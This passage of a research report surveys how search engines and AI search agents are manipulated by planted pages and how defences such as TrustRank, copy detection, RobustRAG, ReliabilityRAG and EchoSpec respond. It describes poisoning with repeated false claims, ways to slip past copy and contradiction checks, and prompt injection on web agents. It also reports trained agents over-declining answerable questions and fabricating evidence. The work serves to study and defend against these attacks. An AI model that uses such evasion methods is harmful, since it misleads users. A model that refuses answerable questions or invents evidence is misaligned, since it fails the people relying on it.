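Documents from the antitrust case *United States v. Google* suggest that Google's current version of PageRank also starts from trusted sites. One exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), contains notes from a call that Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim had with lawyers, consultants and a computer science expert. The notes describe PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" and as one of the inputs to Google's quality score.

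That description fits a seeded method much better than the original formula, which used no known good sources. But the notes are a partly redacted summary of a conversation, and they don't show how Google chooses the sources or calculates the distance. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted the line in its September ruling on remedies, but in the same passage it described PageRank in the traditional way, as based on the number and importance of the links to a page. The documents are good evidence that Google measures distance from trusted sites, but they don't establish that it uses TrustRank.

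PageRank, which is based on links, is also only one of several factors in the quality score, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Nayak recalled that content farms had caused trouble for an older signal called Anchor, which measured a document's quality partly by how many others linked to it. Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response. Kim, who started the page quality team around that time, said the farms had paid students 50 cents per article and produced thousands of articles on each topic.

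According to the notes from Nayak's call, Google also avoids ranking pages simply by how many clicks they are likely to get, because clicks are easy to manipulate and don't reliably show that a result helped the user.

Some of this protection depends on secrecy. Kim said that competitors could easily reverse engineer the quality score if they had the right data, because it stays largely the same from one query to the next. Google was resisting orders to share data at the time, so it had a reason to stress this risk. But Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, or are safe only because they aren't used where much is at stake. He compares this to cryptography before it had a formal theory, and proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee that holds even under very pessimistic assumptions.

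The protections of ordinary search may not fully carry over to AI products. Nayak's notes describe FastSearch, which supplies search results to the Gemini app and to Google's cloud customers. They present it as a demonstration of RankEmbed, a signal based on embedding retrieval. RankEmbed is very fast and works well on common queries, but it can perform poorly on rare ones, where an attacker is also most likely to find a data void. The notes don't specify how much weight FastSearch gives to page quality, so it's unclear whether a page far from any trusted site would have a better chance there than in ordinary search.

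### Attacks on the edge of the trusted set

Seeds make links from trusted sites more valuable to spammers, who can no longer substitute links from their own pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues saw this problem from the beginning. In their seven-page example, a spam page with one link from a good page received a trust score of 0.13, slightly higher than the 0.12 of a good page elsewhere in the network. A good page with no incoming links scored zero.

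The easiest way to get a link from a trusted site is to post it there. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers adding links to seemingly innocent messages on unmoderated message boards. A link in a comment on a busy page may pass on little trust, because the page divides its score among all its links, but a program can post thousands of comments. A spammer can also pay for a link on a page with fewer links. A link on a page with 5 links passes on 40 times as much trust as one on a page with the same score and 200 links.

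Spammers can also trick people into linking to their sites. A "honey pot" is a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software documentation, but also contains hidden links to spam pages. People link to the documentation in good faith, and some of the trust their links carry passes to the spam pages. This attack is hard to prevent because each person who links to the honey pot is making a reasonable judgment about what they can see.

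A spammer can take over existing links by buying an expired domain. If a charity closes and a spammer buys its domain, other sites may keep linking to it for years. Requiring seeds to have an identifiable owner makes this less likely to happen to a seed, but it doesn't protect the thousands of sites that receive trust from the seeds.

A trusted host can cause the same problem without changing owners if it lets strangers publish, as many of the sites that agents cite do. The researchers largely avoided this problem in the AltaVista experiment by excluding 22 sites that hosted personal pages, because each site's pages were too mixed for it to count as good or bad. They noted that scoring individual pages would solve this. Page scores would help a search engine distinguish a careful post from spam on the same site, but a new page would have few links of its own to judge it by.

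Search engines can also spread distrust. They start with known spam sites and pass a bad score from each spam page back to the pages that link to it. If good pages rarely link to spam, a page that does is suspect. This can expose boosting pages, which have to link to the target to help it. A spammer can't give a competitor a bad score just by linking to it, because only a site's own outgoing links count against it.

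However, penalizing sites that link to spam could hurt a message board whose owner never chose the links that strangers posted in its comments. A spammer can also abandon a distrusted domain and start again with a new one. Distrust therefore works best combined with trusted seed sites, so that a new domain starts with no trust and has to earn some before it can rank well.

An endorsement is weak evidence when anyone can create the endorser with almost no money or effort. If trust instead starts from a chosen set of seed sites, creating more endorsers no longer helps, so attackers target reputable sites that accept strangers' posts, sell links or let their domains lapse. Defenders can monitor these ways in more closely than the whole web, but they can't block them all without also shutting out honest newcomers.

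## Judging sites by their facts, and the limits of spam enforcement

TrustRank scores sites by following links from checked sites. It doesn't use what a page claims, so an accurate site that nobody links to scores zero. Other methods compare the claims that pages make.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

When sources disagree, the simplest method is to accept the claim that most of them make. *Truth discovery* instead estimates how reliable each source is and gives more reliable sources more weight when deciding which claims are true (*A Survey on Truth Discovery*, 2015). This is circular, because it judges a source's reliability by whether its claims are true. TruthFinder, an algorithm that Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, starts with a guess about how reliable the sources are, then alternates between estimating which claims are true and updating the reliability estimates.

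*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Only source A is right about all five researchers. Sources D and E copied from C and made some errors in copying.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
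| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simplified form of truth discovery uses two rules:

belief in a claim = trust in the sources that make it / trust in all the sources

trust in a source = average belief in its claims

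Suppose A, B and C are the only sites and start with equal trust. In the first round, all three agree on Bernstein's employer and all three disagree on Carey's. For each of the other researchers, two of the three name the correct employer. Averaging the beliefs in each site's claims gives A a trust score of 0.67, B 0.60 and C 0.53. In the second round, the belief that Carey works at UC Irvine is 0.67 / 1.80 = 0.37, ahead of AT&T at 0.33 and BEA at 0.30. The method has found Carey's real employer, whereas a simple vote would end in a three-way tie.

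Adding D and E reverses the result.

| Trust score | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources, round 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Three sources, round 2 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Five sources, round 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Five sources, round 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

C and its copies now outvote A and B on DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Winning those votes raises their trust scores, which gives the same wrong claims more weight in the next round. Colluding sites could exploit the method in the same way. Truth discovery can then do more harm than a simple vote, because the colluders also gain influence over questions where they would otherwise be in the minority.

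TruthFinder's own formula instead calculates the probability that at least one of the sources supporting a claim is right. Three supporting sources, each with a trust of 0.8, give a claim a probability of 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, however many other sources disagree. A dampening factor lowers this figure to allow for copying, but in the example TruthFinder still accepted everything C claimed.

### Shared errors reveal copying

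Two honest sources will often agree because both are right. They will seldom make the same mistake independently, since there are usually many wrong answers and only one right one. Dong and colleagues turned this into a test for copying. Let ε be the chance that an independent source gets a fact wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier copied any particular fact. Each fact that two sources both cover then multiplies the odds of copying by one of these ratios:

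same true answer: 1 − c + c / (1 − ε)

same false answer: 1 − c + cn / ε

different answers: 1 − c

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the ratios are 1.2 for a shared true answer, 40.2 for a shared false answer and 0.2 for a differing answer. A and B share three true answers and differ on two, which multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07. C and D share two true answers and three false ones, which multiplies the odds by about 94,000.

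The algorithm starts without any labels showing which answers are false, so it alternates between estimating which sources copy and which answers are true. In the researchers' run, it first gave A and B an 87% chance of being connected, because they agreed on three facts. After it had provisionally decided which answers were true, that figure fell to 18%, while the estimated chance of copying among C, D and E stayed high. It then discounted the likely copies, so C, D and E together counted for about 1.25 votes.

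That was enough to correct the answers for DeWitt and Halevy, but for Carey, BEA still beat UC Irvine by 1.25 votes to 1. A fuller version that also weighted sources by accuracy corrected Carey's answer in the fourth round. It finally estimated A's accuracy at 97% and C's at 40%. The researchers warn that the algorithm must start allowing for copying in the first round. Otherwise, a source with many copies wins the early votes, and the algorithm then treats its errors as correct.

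An attacker who knows the test can avoid it. Suppose two planted sites cover five facts, differ on four harmless ones and agree on one lie. The ratio is 40.2 × 0.2⁴ = 0.06, so they look independent. Synthetic consensus is similar, because its pages vary but agree on the one claim that matters. The test is also weaker in a data void. If only the attacker's sites cover a subject, their lies win the vote, and the algorithm treats the lies they share as true.

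### Scoring 5.6 million sites by their facts

At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried to score websites by the accuracy of their facts in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than 2 billion pages.

The programs made far more mistakes than the pages, so a simple method would have counted the programs' errors against the websites. The researchers therefore estimated four things together: whether a page stated a fact, whether the fact was true, how accurate the site was, and how reliable each program was. If several good programs read "USA" on a page and one poor program reads "Kenya", the model can attribute the error to the poor program.

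The method scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites, about a fifth of the sites in the data. The rest had too few usable facts. Across 2,000 random sites, the scores had almost no relation to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

The researchers also inspected 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking sites by links therefore missed many good but obscure ones.

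This method also worked better with a trusted starting point. When the researchers used Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the initial accuracy estimates, the model's score for separating true claims from false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied many of the test's answers, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

Twelve of the 100 inspected sites had too few non-trivial facts. A Hindi film site, for example, could earn a high score mostly by stating that its films were in Hindi. This suggests an attack, in which a site publishes many easy truths to earn trust for one lie. With 999 correct facts and one false one, its accuracy is 99.9% even after counting the lie. *Integrating Conflicting Data* weights a source of accuracy A by:

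ln(nA / (1 − A))

With ten possible wrong answers, the attacker's site has a weight of 9.2, while a site that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 3.7. A false claim on the attacker's site therefore outweighs two honest sites that contradict it.

Dong and colleagues suggest ignoring trivial facts and facts unrelated to a site's main subject. An attacker who wanted to lie about a vitamin, for example, would then have to publish accurate information about vitamins first. But the attacker could copy that information from an accurate reference work, and copy detection would have trouble flagging it, because accurate sources are expected to agree.

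### Detecting spam from its text

A search engine can also look for signs of spam in a page's text. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) trained a classifier on features such as the length of the title and how much the page shrank when compressed, since repetitive text shrinks more. The classifier caught 86% of the spam in a sample of 17,168 pages and misclassified about 3% of all pages.

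These features worked because spammers in 2006 stuffed pages with keywords and reused templates. Language models can write varied, grammatical text cheaply, so the features probably catch much less spam now. They also never measured accuracy, so a well-written page about a nonexistent supplement could pass.

### Publishers who adapt to the ranking

Any published or guessable ranking rule changes what people write. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models this as a game between publishers who want to rank first. The standard principle in search is to order pages by their probability of being relevant. The paper proves that this can be suboptimal once publishers change their pages in response, and that adding randomness to the ranking sometimes serves users better overall.

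In one example, 55 of every 100 people searching for vitamin D want to know which brand to buy, and 45 want to know how much to take. Publishers X and Y can each write one page. X would satisfy 90% of readers on either subject, while Y would satisfy 80% on brands and 20% on doses.

If the search engine always puts the better page first, X writes about brands and gets all 55 readers. Y can't outrank X there, so Y writes about doses. The number of satisfied readers is 0.9 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 58.5. If the publishers swapped subjects, the number would be 0.8 × 55 + 0.9 × 45 = 84.5, but X would soon return to brands to take Y's larger audience.

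Now suppose the engine picks the top page at random whenever both pages cover the same subject. If X returned to brands, it would get only half of the 55 readers, fewer than the 45 who want doses, so X stays with doses. The original arrangement is also stable, so randomness allows the better outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

These publishers differ in skill, but none of them lies. If some pages were false, randomness would do harm by sometimes moving a planted page to the top. Shah and Ozgur's agents lost most of their accuracy when one false article appeared there.

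### Google's campaigns against spam

Search engines keep changing their rules as spammers adapt. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced the update later known as Panda, which lowered the rank of sites with copied or low-value content and noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. In April 2012, Penguin targeted keyword stuffing and artificial links. Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of English queries. Neither figure measures how much the results improved.

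In March 2024, Google added three rules, which Nieman Lab (2024) described:

- **Expired domain abuse:** buying a lapsed domain to exploit its old reputation.
- **Scaled content abuse:** mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, which, according to Google (2024), includes doing so with AI.
- **Site reputation abuse:** publishing someone else's material on a trusted site so that it ranks higher.

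Google expected these changes and its earlier work to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, by its own evaluation.

The rule on site reputation addresses a weakness that search engines share with agents. In *Annex 1* (2026), a submission to the UK's competition regulator, Google explained that it applies a site's overall reputation to every page on the site. All else being equal, the same content ranks higher on a site with a better reputation. This helps Google judge a new page with no record of its own, but it also lets the site's owner rent out the site's reputation.

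The most common case Google sees is a newspaper that hosts a coupon company's pages. *Annex 1* quotes a co-founder of one such company, who said it helped publishers earn money by "leveraging the domain authority they already had". People in the industry call this practice "parasite SEO".

Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* tightened the rule in November 2024. A publisher could no longer defend an arrangement by citing its own involvement, such as part-ownership or editorial oversight. Freelance articles, users' posts and affiliate links remained acceptable unless the purpose was to exploit the host's ranking. Google therefore has to judge intent, which is much harder than checking who wrote a page.

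### The European dispute over rented reputation

Publishers objected that the rule penalised a legitimate source of income. The German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025, according to The Current, and in November the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) reported that the Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried commercial partners' content. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the investigation misguided and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim.

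Google partly gave way. According to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), the penalties its reviewers impose under the rule stopped applying to searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) on 30 August 2026, but still apply elsewhere. For searches in the area, Google may instead treat the offending section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits.

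Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the two remedies may have similar results. A penalty pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, while separation removes the borrowed reputation that gave it that position. But Google hasn't said how long separation takes, and meanwhile the same page can rank well in Berlin and badly in Boston. Google's AI features use its core ranking systems, so their results could differ in the same way.

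A Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have formally closed the case. The €890 million in fines it imposed on Google in July 2026 were for other practices in Google Search and Google Play.

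It seems better for an agent to judge a rented section, or a stranger's forum post, separately from the host site's reputation, since this doesn't require anyone to prove bad intent. This approach does discard some useful information, because a careful newspaper may check its partners' work.

### How long the improvements last

Google offers the review site HouseFresh as evidence that its rule works. HouseFresh lost traffic in 2023 to sites that Google says were abusing their reputations, and recovered after enforcement began. But Google chose the example to persuade a regulator, and other ranking changes could have contributed to the recovery.

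Independent evidence from before the 2024 rules is less encouraging. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more optimised for search, carry more affiliate links and show signs of lower text quality. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the search results did. Search engine updates, especially Google's, reduced the spam, but usually only temporarily.

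An affiliate link doesn't make a review false, so the study doesn't measure how often the results misled people. Still, product recommendations are one of the main things people ask search agents for, and an agent that uses these engines starts from the same results.

### Following the money

Spammers can replace a blocked domain within minutes. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of the business that was harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. They then traced the domains, the hosting and the sellers, and bought goods from many of the sellers to see which banks processed the payments.

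A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the advertised goods. A seller can replace a lost domain for a few dollars, but finding another bank that will accept a risky business takes much longer. The researchers therefore identified payment as the most promising place to intervene. In a follow-up, *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues found that brand owners' complaints could get merchant accounts closed and seriously disrupt sellers.

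The same approach might work against fake shops that get agents to recommend them, since they need customers' payments too. It would do less against firms that sell planted posts, since many of these firms operate openly and may break no law. It wouldn't stop a propaganda network, which doesn't depend on sales.

### Evidence and analogy

There is direct evidence from both search engines and agents against trusting a whole domain. Google acknowledges that its site-wide signal rewards content that borrows a site's reputation, and the articles that Liu and colleagues planted reached AI answers sooner on favoured sites. There is also good evidence that spam updates have only a short-lived effect on product searches, which affects agents directly through the pages they retrieve.

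The case for copy detection relies more on analogy. Dong and colleagues worked with facts that fit in a table and have one right answer, whereas an agent reads prose, in which two writers can repeat a claim in different words or agree on an opinion. Gemini-3-Flash did endorse an invented product more often as agreeing pages accumulated, much as copied sources gained trust in Dong and colleagues' work. That shows a similar weakness, but not that the same remedy would work. The evidence for random rankings is a theoretical result about publishers competing for readers, and the evidence for blocking payments comes from email spam. Both methods would need testing on agents before anyone relied on them.

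## Defences for agents and what they cost

A developer can defend a search agent when the search engine selects pages, when the model reads them, or when the system combines them into an answer.

### Choosing which pages the agent can read

The simplest defence is an allow-list, a fixed set of domains that the agent may read. Any developer using Anthropic's search tool can supply one. A list of twenty medical sites might be enough for a hospital's drug-dosing assistant, and pages from an attacker's new domain would never reach the model. No list that short would cover shopping or local services. An allow-list also lets in everything on its domains, including posts by strangers.

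A seed-based score such as TrustRank covers far more of the web, because a new site can earn trust without anyone adding it by hand. Such a score doesn't stop every planted page. Google apparently measures distance from trusted sites already, but its AI Overviews still repeated Germain's article about hot dogs.

A provenance record lists who published something and where it came from. A publisher can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so software can check whether anyone has altered the text since the publisher signed it. Signatures could expose a page that falsely carries a health agency's name, but they can't show that a page is true. They also can't show that three sites have separate owners, because one party can create many keys.

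Chen and colleagues argue that agents need provenance tracking, checks on whether sources are independent, and checks on chains of citations, because warnings in a prompt can't replace these. They also point out that defending takes more work than attacking, because the attacker publishes a few pages once, while the defender has to check the evidence for every query.

An agent can also look for signs in the text that pages share an origin. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) describes an earlier defence called a provenance gate, which counts pages with the same writing structure as one. The gate reduced the influence of paraphrased copies on research agents. An attacker who knows about it can have a language model give every page a different structure.

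### Training the model to judge sources

In 2024, researchers tried giving models credibility ratings for the passages they read. Credibility-aware generation trains a model on passages labelled with their credibility. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, CrAM, which scores each passage with a separate credibility estimator, then reduces the model's attention to low-scoring passages so that they have less influence on its output. Both methods depend on the ratings, so an attacker who gets a misleading passage rated as credible can still mislead the model.

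A model can instead estimate reliability from a source's record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "peers", other models that suggest answers. In one experiment, one peer had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other had been wrong in all five. Reinforcement learning made a small Qwen model more accurate, but the model hardly used the record. When the reliable peer gave the wrong answer and the unreliable peer gave the right one, the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 86.5% to 81.1%, much less than it would have if the model had relied on the record.

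Their method separates the record from the new answers:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. During training, it earns a reward for naming the reliable one.
2. The model sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history.

A persuasive new answer therefore can't influence the profiles. When peers gave answers without reasoning, the method raised the small model's accuracy on coding questions from 75.7% to 89.2%. Larger models benefited without extra training. With one reliable peer and three deceptive ones, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on science questions rose from 90% to 100%, and GPT-5.2's from 92.5% to 97.5%. The test had only 40 questions, so these gains amount to four and two more correct answers, respectively.

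The obvious attack is to build a good record and then lie. When the trusted peer started giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The method makes a model more vulnerable to this attack because it makes the model use the peer's record.

Applying the method to websites would be harder, because an agent seldom has a log of a site's earlier answers to similar questions. A developer would also have to decide which topics a site's good record should count for, since a site that is accurate about phones may be unreliable about medicine. Models already set some limits themselves. In Guan's experiment, most models gave less weight to an accurate forecaster's explanations of natural events if the forecaster credited a river spirit for the forecasts.

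### Training agents to search past repeated claims

Most agents learn to search by earning a reward for correct final answers. Yang and colleagues found that this training can make agents more vulnerable to repeated false claims. Their agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia to answer questions that required several articles. The researchers added up to eight paraphrases of a false claim, which they call echoes, and left the article with the right answer in place.

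The agents included Search-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to use search, and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One echo overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that an agent had previously got right, and eight echoes overturned 58% to 66%. Search-R1 did worst, and the largest Qwen model did no better than the smallest.

The echoes worked mainly by keeping the article out of the search results. Each search returned only three passages, so the echoes could take up all three, and agents tended to stop searching once they found a passage that stated an answer. Three of the agents tested followed the eight echoes in 25% to 34% of cases when they had found the article, and in 70% to 85% when they hadn't. Filtering the retrieved pages can't fix this if the article isn't among them.

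EchoSpec therefore trains the agent to keep searching. The agent first learns from example searches that continue past the echoes to the article. Reinforcement learning then gives it these rewards:

- +1 for a correct answer after finding the article, or for declining to answer when the researchers have deleted the evidence.
- 0 for declining to answer a question that it could have answered.
- −λ for a wrong answer.

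A correct answer without the article earns between 0 and 1, and the agent gets a bonus for finding the article regardless of its answer.

Suppose the agent has found the article and has a probability p of answering correctly. The average reward for answering is:

p − λ(1 − p)

Let p be the agent's chance of being right and λ the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining, which earns 0, when p > λ / (1 + λ). If λ is 0.5, the agent should answer when it is more than 33% sure. Ordinary training sets λ to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining. When the evidence was missing, one Qwen model declined to answer 47% of the time before ordinary training and between 3% and 14% of the time afterwards.

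A common way of scaling rewards cancels this penalty. Training often compares a group of attempts at one question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four attempts declines to answer, earning 0, and three are wrong, earning −λ. The average is −3λ/4 and the standard deviation is λ√3/4, so the attempt that declined scores:

(3λ/4) / (λ√3/4) = √3 ≈ 1.73

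λ has disappeared, so even a tiny penalty pushes the agent just as hard towards declining. With λ at 0.1, agents trained this way declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. EchoSpec avoids the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

After EchoSpec training, eight echoes overturned 29% to 31% of previously correct answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than for seven published agents trained with reinforcement learning. The training also worked with search methods the agent had not used before. But with eight echoes, the agent found the article only 26% to 27% of the time, though this was nearly four times the earlier rate.

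The training also leaves the agent open to an attacker who edits the article. In some training examples, the researchers changed the article and rewarded the agent for giving the changed answer. This teaches the agent to follow the primary source over copies, so it would follow a false edit too.

Another training method, from *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (October 2026), rewards answers for recognising which sources are independent and for handling conflicts between them. Training on this reward alone raised the average grade that an independent judge gave a model from 2.83 to 4.19. The search results were fixed, so the model learned to make better use of the pages it was given but did not learn to search for better ones.

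Training on misleading pages can also backfire. *SOAR* (2026) replaced the correct evidence in some training examples with misleading information. Search-R1 learned to distrust outside sources, and its rate of fabricating evidence rose by 2.15%, compared with 0.33% for the paper's own method. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents to resist prompt injection, in which instructions are planted on pages, but doesn't teach them to judge false claims.

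### Reading each page separately

When a model reads all its search results together, one false page can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved passages. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each page, so a planted page can corrupt only one answer, and then combines the answers.

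For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose an attacker can plant at most k′ pages. The result is certain if, among the remaining pages:

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

If six honest pages support one answer and a seventh supports another, the lead is five, so three planted pages can't overturn it. Three planted pages could overturn a four-to-two vote, where the lead is only two. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence, because it doesn't depend on what the planted pages contain.

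Free-text answers are harder to count. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. When all ten pages produce an answer, the researchers' settings keep only keywords that appear in at least two answers. A page claiming that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain therefore can't get "Fuji" onto the list by itself.

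RobustRAG guaranteed that Mistral-7B would answer at least 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly when one of ten pages was planted, whatever that page contained. For short free-text answers, the guarantee fell to 38%, although the model answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. In a test with planted false claims, the defence cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. The guarantee disappeared when half the pages were planted. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary answering, and its evaluation didn't include questions that require combining several pages.

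Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG also gets a separate answer from each page. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. The language model writes its final answer from that set.

The method removes every planted page if the contradiction checks are perfect, the honest pages all agree, each planted page contradicts them, and planted pages make up less than half the results. The honest pages then form the largest consistent set, and adding a planted page would create a contradiction. When the checks can make mistakes, the proof holds only if at most one fifth of the pages are planted and error rates are low. The chance of failure then shrinks as the number of pages grows. In simulations with ten pages, the method usually coped with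 about three planted ones.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in percent on 100 questions, with ten results each and at most one planted false page.

| Method | No attack | False page ranked first | False page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answering | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG repeatedly samples small groups of pages, choosing higher-ranked pages more often, and compares the groups' answers. If planted pages hold 10% of the total sampling weight, a sample of two pages contains none of them 0.9² = 81% of the time. With 20 samples, the chance that fewer than half are free of planted pages is at most 2.1%. In tests with planted commands, the attack on Mistral-7B succeeded about 1% of the time when the planted page ranked 50th and about 22% when it ranked first. RobustRAG did better against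 the first-ranked page. Discarding irrelevant pages can leave a top-ranked planted page with far more than its original share of the weight.

The researchers also tried an attack designed to evade the contradiction check. If the right answer was A, they planted a page instructing the model to answer "A or B", which the checker rarely treated as contradicting A. When the planted page ranked first, it entered the chosen set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose A when given the honest pages alongside the planted one.

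Shen and colleagues treat search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent decades fighting spam, while Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it. The evidence on product questions favours caution about relying on rank, since pages that any account holder could write often ranked first in Luo and Chen's searches.

Both methods also need enough honest pages that answer the question. In Shen and colleagues' three question sets, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved pages contained the correct answer word for word. For their tests with several planted pages, the researchers replaced the other pages with rewritten versions of pages that did contain the correct answer, so the methods did better than they would with ordinary search results.

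### Ten results, three of them planted

Recommendations are especially difficult for these methods because honest reviewers disagree. Suppose a user asks which vitamin D supplement to buy, and one seller has planted three of the ten results. The seller's pages recommend brand X, and three of the honest pages discuss doses without recommending a brand.

The table compares three ways of counting the other seven pages. In the seed-weighted vote, a checked site counts as 1, and each link between a page and the nearest checked site reduces the page's weight by 20%. A page with no chain of links to a checked site counts as 0.

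| Brand | Pages recommending it | Plain vote | One vote per origin | Seed-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Three of the seller's own sites | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A checked laboratory and a newspaper it links to | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | A magazine the laboratory links to | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | A new reviewer who ran careful tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Brand X wins the plain vote. When each origin gets one vote, X loses only if the agent can tell that all three sites have the same owner. If it connects only two of them, X and A tie at two votes each. The seed-weighted vote doesn't require the agent to identify the owner, but it gives the careful new reviewer the same score as the seller.

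RobustRAG can't guarantee a good answer here because Brand A leads the other honest choices by only one vote and would need a lead of more than three. ReliabilityRAG could do worse. It discards pages that don't answer the question. If it also treats different recommendations as contradictions, the largest consistent set left is the seller's three pages, and the language model would read only those.

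Now suppose the seller posts the same three recommendations on a forum that is one of the checked sites. If every post inherits the forum's weight of 1, brand X's seed-weighted score rises from 0 to 3, and X wins. Counting each domain only once reduces X's score to 1, so A wins again. The seller can bring the score back to 3 by posting on three different trusted forums. This is cheap, as Liu and colleagues showed by buying planted posts.

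The agent could instead score each post separately, but then an honest new post from someone with useful experience would start near zero, just like the seller's. If the agent combines seed weights with one vote per domain, the attacker at least has to get onto several trusted sites, which is harder than registering several domains.

### What researchers have tested

None of these experiments tested a defence on a current frontier agent that was freely searching the live web.

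| Defence | Models tested | Evidence the models received |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 | Google results with planted passages |
| ReliabilityRAG | Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4o-mini | Google results with planted passages |
| Epistemic Context Learning | Models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Answers from other models |
| EchoSpec | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, up to 8 billion parameters | A fixed copy of Wikipedia |
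| SearchGEO's defensive prompt | Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M2.7 | Stored results with planted pages, plus some live searches |

The SearchGEO test most closely resembles actual use, and its prompt only partly worked. AI companies may also have tested defences privately, as Anthropic did with its guidance on source quality.

### Costs to newcomers and users

Any defence that starts from known sources puts unknown ones at a disadvantage. The new reviewer in the example scored zero despite running careful tests. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every fake add-on in SearchGEO but also rejected genuine ones. If agents send readers mainly to established publishers, those publishers gain more links and attention, which raises their scores further.

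Mistakes in a shared list would spread widely. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, argue that this danger already exists when many people rely on the same AI product. An agent reads only a fixed number of top results, so a small change in a page's score can move the page into or out of those results for a large share of users. The researchers reworded 30 queries and compared the domains cited by seven OpenAI and Gemini models. Every rewording changed the Gemini models' citations. Some of this change is probably random, since Grossman and colleagues found large differences when they repeated a query to Gemini.

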